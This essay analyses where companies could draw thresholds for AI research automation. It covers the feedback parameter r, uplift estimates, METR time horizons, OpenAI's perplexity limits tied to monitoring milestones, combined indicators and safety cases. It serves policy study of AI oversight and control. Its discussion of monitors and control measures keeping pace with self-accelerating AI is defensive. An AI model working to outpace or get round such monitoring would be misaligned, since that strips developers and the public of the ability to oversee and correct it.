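A line can be arbitrary and still useful. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour gives drivers and police a shared definition of "too fast", even though a driver's reflexes don't suddenly change at that speed. The boiling point of water is a different kind of line because it marks a physical change in the water.

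When automation grows gradually, the models on either side of an arbitrary line are nearly identical, so putting the line slightly too high or too low does little harm by itself. The problem arises when the required response changes sharply at the line, so that one model needs no safeguards and a nearly identical one requires a halt. A company close to such a line would have a strong incentive to argue that a threshold of 2.2 is just as sensible as 2, and it would be right. A line that marked a real change would be harder to dispute.

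### When progress sustains itself

The best candidate for a real change is the point at which AI progress starts to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues define this as the point where AI is enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff or training compute. Below that point, better models help build their successors, but progress still slows unless people keep adding resources.

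Researchers often describe the condition with a number called *r*. Count all the research a laboratory has ever done on its software as its cumulative research input. If doubling this input yields *r* doublings of software efficiency, then each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. Suppose also that AI does all the research, and that the amount of research grows in step with efficiency, because twice as efficient software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. After each doubling, the laboratory then gets through research twice as fast, so each doubling takes

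2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. The table applies this to the example laboratory, whose algorithms become three times as efficient each year and so take about 7.6 months over the first doubling.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | What happens to the pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
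| 0.8 | 1.19 | Halves after 40 months |
| 1 | 1 | Stays the same |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | Doubles after 35 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | Doubles after 18 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | Doubles after 13 months |

In the long run, progress fizzles out at 0.8, while at 1.2 the doublings get shorter until some other limit stops them. But even at 1.2, the pace of software progress takes nearly three years to double. A laboratory could therefore pass the important change, from progress that fizzles out to progress that accelerates, long before it met any of the pace thresholds.

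The change is also smooth. While people still do some of the research, or chips for experiments are scarce, doubling efficiency less than doubles the amount of research. If research grows as efficiency to the power *s*, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − *s*) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates by itself once *r* × *s* is above 1. With *r* = 1.2, the line is at *s* = 0.83. At *s* = 0.80, each doubling takes 2% longer than the last, and at *s* = 0.87, each takes 2% or 3% less time. If the last doubling took 7.6 months, the length of the next would differ by about 11 days between the two cases. Nobody would notice crossing the line that month, even though it changes where progress is heading.

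### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from past data that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the returns to software research (*r*) in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their estimates lie on both sides of *r* = 1, with a lot of probability above it. They think these estimates make a self-sustaining acceleration plausible, but warn that the estimates rely on very imperfect measures of research inputs and outputs.

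In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated whether the feedback was already strong enough. They took *r* to be about 1, because algorithms and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. They measured capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute has corresponded to about 6.5 points. With *r* = 1, the feedback is strong enough if research effort also rises at least 2.7-fold over those 6.5 points, or roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

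The actual figure seems to be lower. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and used the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff later reported with Mythos Preview, which works out to about 9% per point. They think fourfold is very likely too high, so the true figure may be lower still. They conclude that progress is not yet accelerating by itself but that the feedback is getting stronger, because each recent generation of models has helped researchers more than the early ones did.

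The conclusion is fragile, mostly because it is sensitive to the value of *r*. The next table changes only the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, using estimates from the range given earlier.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | *r* | Productivity gain needed per index point | Length of each doubling at 9% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% | 1.55 times the last |
| 3× | 1 | 15% | 1.35 times the last |
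| 10× | 2.1 | 7% | 0.94 times the last |

The tenfold estimate already meets the condition. It is a defensible choice because it covers the whole development process, while the threefold estimate covers only pre-training. But research inputs have probably grown faster than threefold lately, which would lower *r* again.

Newer reports of uplift, from the October polls of Anthropic's staff, are weak evidence and don't settle the matter. Staff reported twice the uplift from Anthropic's best internal model that they had reported from Mythos 5. If the internal model was seven points ahead of Mythos 5, uplift grew by 10% per point, which is less than the middle row requires. If it was four points ahead, uplift grew by 19% per point, which is more than the row requires.

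### Why nobody can read off *r* in time

The first difficulty is that individual doubling times are hard to measure. If the example laboratory's first doubling takes 7.6 months, its second takes 6.7 months with *r* = 1.2 and 9.0 months with *r* = 0.8. Epoch AI's interval for such a doubling, 4.5 to 14.3 months, contains both. The laboratory would need several more doublings to tell the two cases apart, and any acceleration would already be under way by then.

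Researchers also can't observe the feedback alone, because no laboratory will hold its other inputs fixed. Laboratories keep buying chips and hiring people, which also affects how fast they progress. To separate these effects, researchers need to know how fast each input grows and what share of spending it takes. Spending on the chips that run AI researchers isn't public. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, but it hasn't reported how large the share became.

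The method that Cunningham and colleagues use is also less reliable if AI starts to accelerate its own development, which is when the estimate matters most. It calculates *r* by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, which is exact only while efficiency grows at a steady rate, and they don't expect growth to stay steady in that case. The past data comes almost entirely from research by people. AI systems doing research may run out of easy improvements sooner than people did, or find ones that people would never have found.

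OpenAI's Pachocki thinks progress might jump instead. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he describes giving open mathematical problems to the company's models for more than a year. After an upgrade to a better base model, groundbreaking results started arriving one after another. He considers a similar rush of discoveries about pre-training conceivable as soon as 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring would improve fast enough to let the company use all of them. This would be a real breakpoint, but a framework couldn't specify it in advance. OpenAI didn't know beforehand that this upgrade would make the difference in mathematics. As Pachocki says, deep learning also depends more on experiments than mathematics does, so the discoveries might come more slowly.

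### Earlier and milder thresholds

If nobody can find the real line in time, a developer can draw arbitrary ones earlier and attach lighter duties to them. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic's checkpoint on the way to its main research threshold was AI that could complete software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

The checkpoint was much more concrete than the thresholds around it, but the date it was passed depends on who measures it. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-5 reached a time horizon of three hours in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. Yet in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of the company's real research tasks of two to four hours on their own. Someone who required a 50% success rate would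 have declared the checkpoint passed in 2025 based on METR's measure, but not yet passed in October 2026 based on OpenAI's results.

By then Anthropic had changed its rules. The numbering of its new thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, caused an argument because Anthropic also numbers its standards of protection, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). An Anthropic employee described AI R&D-4 as an ASL-4 threshold, but critics pointed out that the policy required only ASL-3 security for it, which Anthropic had already put in place. A model that could replace a junior researcher would therefore have required a written case about misalignment but no new security.

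The employee was right that Anthropic had defined the thresholds and tested Claude Opus 4 against them, but the critics had the better point about what people would expect from the numbers. One critic wished that Anthropic had put AI R&D-4 at the old checkpoint, so that the company could practise applying its policy before it suddenly had an endless supply of automated researchers. This is a good argument for early thresholds in general, because a company that has never halted or tightened anything under its own rules will do so for the first time when the stakes are highest.

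In April 2026, Google supplemented its alert thresholds with a second kind of early threshold, called tracked levels. These describe lower capabilities that matter in their own right and call for proportionate safeguards. frontierrisk welcomes the tracked levels because they address risks that are not yet severe, but finds the wording vague. For chemical and biological weapons, the only difference between the lower level and the main one is that the lower level refers to "significant" instead of "severe" harm, and Google doesn't explain how the two differ. None of the tracked levels is defined by how much AI speeds up research.

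A series of thresholds is also easier to apply when measurements are poor. METR's October interval runs from 1.5× to 2.8×, so Anthropic and its critics can argue indefinitely about whether the company has passed a single line at 2×. With lines at 1.25×, 1.5×, 2× and 3×, the same estimate shows that Anthropic had passed the first, had almost certainly passed the second, and had probably not reached the fourth. Most of the safeguards would then be due even if the two sides still disagreed about the third line.

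A developer could tighten its safeguards continuously rather than in steps. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that control and security measures increase in tandem with automation. This approach suits monitoring, which a company can extend to a few more systems each month, much better than it suits a halt. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell how much protection the developer should have in place at any given moment.

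### A limit on the length of tasks

The critics who want OpenAI to halt at a time horizon of two months chose that length because a good researcher working without AI might need about two months to produce a paper that a leading conference would accept. They call the number somewhat arbitrary but insist that there is good reason to commit to a concrete one.

Even this number needs a definition. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours. If the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and doubled every 3.5 months, the pace the critics assume, it would reach 330 hours about 17 months later, in the summer of 2027. If two months meant every hour on the calendar, the horizon would have to reach about 1,460 hours, which would take two years.

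Measurement is a much bigger problem. Lee reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours, a 13-fold range that equals 13 months of progress at the assumed rate. The interval is so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its abilities ended. METR regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and the proposed limit is about 20 times that.

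Harder tasks would help, but they are expensive because METR needs skilled people to do each one to find out how long it takes. Fifty two-month tasks would take more than eight years of work for a single attempt at each. Longer tasks are also more likely to have goals that shift along the way, and experts are more likely to disagree about whether someone has done them well. A time horizon of a few hours therefore makes a decent early threshold. Nobody can tell whether a company has crossed a two-month threshold until someone builds a set of much longer tasks.

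### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed basing limits on perplexity, which developers already measure. The company tracks the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. Pachocki made the case for the proposal in an essay on 22 November. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on the essay eight days later with a call for industry-wide limits.

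In OpenAI's essay, Pachocki reports logarithmic values for text from the company's internal code. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, these values convert into the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next piece of text.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right next piece | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
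| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

He wants developers to agree on a first value that none of them will exceed until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Altman and Brockman would likewise make monitoring the test for passing the first threshold. In OpenAI's later text, they add that the limits can move as confidence in safety techniques increases and as people's own capabilities grow. The proposal is therefore a relative threshold, like Amodei's checkpoints, and perplexity determines when developers must show they are ready.

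This measure can be applied without knowing what AI contributed. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 meets the limit whether people, AI or a large purchase of chips got it there. The measure is also available as soon as pre-training ends, before the model has tools or users. Progress on it has no natural break either, so the proposal is openly for a useful line rather than a natural one.

But perplexity would not have reflected most of the progress between 2023 and 2025. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity values hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. By Lee's figures, METR's time horizon rose about 90-fold over the same period, from four minutes to about six hours. Almost all the gain came from post-training, above all from teaching models to reason. Under a limit on perplexity alone, a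 laboratory could make another gain of that size without using any of its allowance. OpenAI hasn't specified which other evaluations would make up for this or how much they would count.

A limit also needs numbers that mean the same thing at every company. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and each developer cuts text up differently. A fairer unit is

bits per byte = log-perplexity / (bytes per token × ln 2)

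With four bytes per token, a log-perplexity of 0.8 is 0.29 bits per byte. A model that uses three-byte tokens and predicts the same text equally well has a log-perplexity of 0.6, so it would appear to be far beyond the next limit without being any better.

Microsoft has shown that a fair comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own text, divided up the same way, and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. As Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, noted in a statement that thezvi quotes, this was a special case, and a shared standard would need a different unit and different texts. Those texts would have to be kept secret from the people who train the models, since a model predicts a text too well if it has already seen it. An outside body would presumably have to keep them.

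Two further problems affect where to put the limits. Some of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some error, and nobody knows how much. If that minimum is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.3, the same step removes only 15%. Evenly spaced limits could therefore allow larger and larger leaps in ability as models approach the minimum. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of how the company measured it. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI had kept little text out of training.

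PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki has not yet set a first limit or a date, and Infocom notes that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits. Publishing the values was still worthwhile. thezvi wants every developer to do the same, even if the values aren't comparable at first, because the trend across one company's models already shows whether its pre-training is speeding up. He says Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do but hasn't proposed a specific measure.

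### Several indicators at once

Each of these measures misses something, so a developer could watch several and act on the overall pattern. Clymer and colleagues, whose paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, suggest tracking how much code AI agents write on their own, whether agents can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them.

They use these indicators to judge how close a laboratory is to two thresholds. A laboratory reaches the first when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. This threshold is unusually easy to picture, and OpenAI has asked its staff a similar question. Their median answer was 40% of headcount, which at face value puts OpenAI a little short of the threshold, though staff may be reluctant to name a larger share of their colleagues.

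The second threshold is AI that needs only a handful of people and "little compute" to improve, within about a year, enough to cause a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues define "little compute" as less than 100 times what leading developers use for training. The example laboratory triples its compute each year, so it would take more than four years to grow 100-fold. They say this threshold may never be crossed, and they call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They still want safeguards in place by then, and warn that most take over two years to prepare.

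A threshold based on several indicators needs a rule for combining them. Suppose a company has three indicators, each of which detects a real acceleration 70% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time.

| Rule | Detects a real acceleration | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 70% | 10% |
| Any of the three | 97% | 27% |
| At least two of the three | 78% | 3% |
| All three | 34% | 0.1% |

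Requiring two of the three indicators is better in both respects than relying on a single one. For a minor safeguard, such as more frequent testing, acting on any one of the three might work better, because a false alarm does little harm. A company would want at least two before a halt.

The figures hold only if the indicators fail independently, which they often don't. For example, staff surveys and internal activity logs may both suggest faster research in the month after a popular new tool arrives, even if research is no faster. A company also has to decide how to weigh its indicators before it collects them. If it collects a dozen and chooses the weights afterwards, it can nearly always find a few that support the opposite conclusion.

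### An argument instead of a line

A more radical answer is to drop the threshold and require the developer to show that each model is safe to use. Engineers in other industries call such an argument a safety case. OpenAI has moved some way in this direction since the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one review before a model goes from training to internal use and another before release. In each review, the company asks whether its protections, taken together, are enough for the model's capabilities and access.

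Safety cases suit gradual automation because nearly identical models get nearly identical arguments. A model that does 89% of the research needs slightly better evidence than one that does 88%. The burden of proof also always lies with the developer. Under a threshold, a developer can treat uncertainty about whether a model has crossed it as a reason to do nothing, while in a safety case the same uncertainty is a gap in the argument that the developer has to fill. OpenAI says the new requirements have slowed its releases, and that it has paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards.

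The objection is that outsiders have no promise to check if a company relies on an argument. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it advertised "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). If a model meets the description of Critical and the company keeps developing it without the required safeguards, anyone who learns of this can say that the company broke its word. If the company has only promised to satisfy itself that a model is safe, it keeps the promise whenever it is satisfied. OpenAI's November text says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which commits the company to little.

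Anthropic's history supports the objection. In 2023, it promised to define the tests for each safety level before training models of the level below, and it later dropped that promise. Critics caught the change by comparing the old and new texts, which they could do only because the promise was so specific.

The existing research thresholds are also hard to check, as defenders of safety cases can point out. Outsiders can't tell what Google means by "substantially", and Anthropic's staff and METR read the same wording differently. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor, and judges that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase. These problems are a reason to write better thresholds, because a safety case that nobody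 outside the company has to accept would be even harder to check.

The two can work together if crossing a line obliges the company to publish its argument. Placing the line slightly wrong then does little damage, because crossing it requires a document rather than a halt, and outsiders can see whether the document exists. Anthropic's old AI R&D-4 threshold came close to this by requiring a written case about misalignment. Anthropic's Risk Reports now follow a fixed schedule instead. That is the easiest commitment to check, but the reports don't come sooner when research speeds up.
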